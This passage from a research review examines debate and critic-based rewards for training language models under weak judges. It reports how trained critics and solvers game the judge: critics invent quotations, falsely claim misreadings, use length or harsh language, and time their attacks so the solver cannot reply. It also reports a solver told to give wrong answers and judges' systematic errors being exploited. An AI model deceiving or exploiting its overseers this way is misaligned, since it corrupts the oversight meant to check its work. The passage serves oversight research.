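*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters makes the judge more accurate, a relationship Radhakrishnan had looked for. The task was again a two-answer version of QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge and verified quotes, and debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

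The researchers generated training data through self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. They then trained the model with a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred of two texts. Judges answered more questions correctly when they read debates between the trained models. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

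This does not contradict the rise from 73.1% to 77.7%, because that gain came from training the judge. The 2024 result matters more for using debate as a reward, since it suggests that a debater learning to persuade this judge mostly learned to argue more informatively. It is also the only published training result of this kind with hidden text and verified quotes, but the models are now old.

### Teaching the judge from examples

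Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 569 samples from human debates. Training on the answer labels improved the judge, but training on human reasoning did not. This may be because most words in a written explanation have little bearing on the verdict, so much of the training teaches the judge to imitate the prose.

Example debates in the prompt helped GPT-4-Turbo but not GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the judges that most need help may be the least able to learn from examples. The labels and examples also came from debaters that had not trained against the judge. A judge that learns from them may recognise familiar mistakes but still be misled by tactics that debaters learn later, which is one reason to keep training the judge alongside the debaters.

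### Letting the model choose its answer

When the experimenter assigns the answers, a model spends half its training defending false ones. Open consultancy avoids this by letting the model choose which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to argue for the alternative.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges accepted wrong choices less often in open debate than in open consultancy, where they accepted right and wrong choices equally often. To see why this matters for training, suppose a model chooses the right answer 80% of the time.

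| Protocol | Right choices the judge accepts | Wrong choices the judge accepts | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 74% | None |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 74% | 30 points |

The two protocols are equally good for getting a single verdict, but very different as rewards. The judge approves the open consultant's answer 90% of the time whether its choice is right or wrong, so training gives it no reason to choose correctly. In open debate, a right choice wins more often than a wrong one, so training can improve the model.

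Judge accuracy can be a misleading guide to the quality of a reward. A judge that accepts every answer becomes more accurate as the model does, but contributes nothing to the model's improvement. Kenton and colleagues did not train any models in the 2024 study, so they did not test whether open debate would lead to better choices.

### Testing the reward before training

The 2026 studies of debate as a reward let the stronger model write its own answer. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, and a critic tried to help it spot mistakes. None of the studies hid a text from the judge or used verified quotes.

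In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves the labels a weak judge would supply, but they did not train on those labels. When the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues consider this the more useful kind of improvement. Approving a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task and concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability.

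In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training without changing a model. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and scored the results. The researchers could then favour the solutions that the judge scored highest, as training would, and see whether these were more often correct. Generating the material for one question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

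On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic raised their accuracy and made the judge harder to fool, and it had a similar effect on formal proofs. On the logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with programming and logic but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

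Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. If that holds in real training, developers could save much of the expense by training only the solver. But Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a more heavily optimised solver might need a stronger critic. The method also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others.

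### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

The same model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and replied. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this method with training on the judge's votes alone, without a critic, and with training on the correct answers. In the first two methods, they used the correct answers only to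 measure the results.

To track judge hacking they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge separates correct solutions from wrong ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge approves TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. The score is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

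Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its MCC is 0.53. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge, the judge might approve 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 72%, but MCC falls to 0.20, because the judge now approves 96 of the 100 solutions.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
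|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The model trained with debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for training on the judge alone and 77.3 for training on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Unlike the performance gap recovered in the reading test, which measures the judge's verdicts, this figure measures the trained model's answers.

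The peaks differ by only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that debate's accuracy did not fall after its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines soon afterwards is hard to use. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

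Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the reward without a critic, and both did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose between two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver had to write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They regard this as a mild test, because a goal learned in training may be harder to remove than one given in a model's instructions.

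### How critics exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, the judge sided with it on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words to prevent this. They think judge hacking is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

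Even with the limit, the critic did not follow its instructions to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It earned rewards only when the judge rejected a solution, and it conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems.

The critic was much less honest with the weakened judge, which could not reason in writing. It often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. It easily swayed the judge, even though the judge had the full solution. A quotation check like the one in the reading test would have caught the invented quotations with very little computation, but not the false claims about misreading.

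A separate team found a more severe version of the problem in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The team trained a Qwen3-30B model on school competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had the last word, it learned to praise the solution in its first message and attack it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply.

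The solver kept improving even as the verdicts became less accurate. This fits the view of Elasky and colleagues that rejecting correct solutions does less harm than approving wrong ones. Training presumably still favored correct solutions, since they survived such attacks more often than wrong ones. The evidence comes from one run of each protocol, on problems the model could mostly solve before training. The team had to limit the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, which Kenton and colleagues think helps explain why the two experiments differ.

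Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on which parts of the debate the developer keeps. In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a critic may lie as long as its attacks push the solver towards correct solutions. That is harder to accept in the reading test, where the judge's verdict is the result and a judge without the story cannot check false claims about it.

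Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary critic almost as useful as an optimised one, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The difference could arise because a long training run gives the solver many chances to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, while selecting the best of 20 solutions gives it few. However, the two studies also used different tasks and judges.

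The judge may limit what a critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that its verdict was too hard to change. Radhakrishnan's results suggest that training the judge as well might help, but no published experiment has yet combined that with this kind of critic.

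### Errors that judges share

Averaging eight votes removes much of the randomness in a judge's verdicts. If the judge has a 30% chance of approving a wrong solution each time, the solver's reward will usually be close to 0.3. But if a particular phrase raises that chance to 90%, the average will be close to 0.9, and adding more votes won't correct the error. The solver learns to exploit systematic errors like this during training because they raise its reward consistently.

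Skill at fooling the judge also carries over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model that learned from correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the rewards of the model that learned from the judge fell less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on others.

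Human judges make systematic errors too. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, identified these errors as a weak point for debate and proposed changes to the protocol that would partly compensate for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata developed the concern in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. A larger jury does not help if its members share the same bias.

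Carro and colleagues' results with panels of model judges give this some support. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed both models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time, so discussion more often moved the minority towards the truth.

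These panels judged debates about fixed statements that the researchers had written, so the results measure a jury's average performance. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury also has to withstand the worst claims a debater could find. Training pushes a debater toward those claims, because the ones that fool every member of the jury earn the highest reward.
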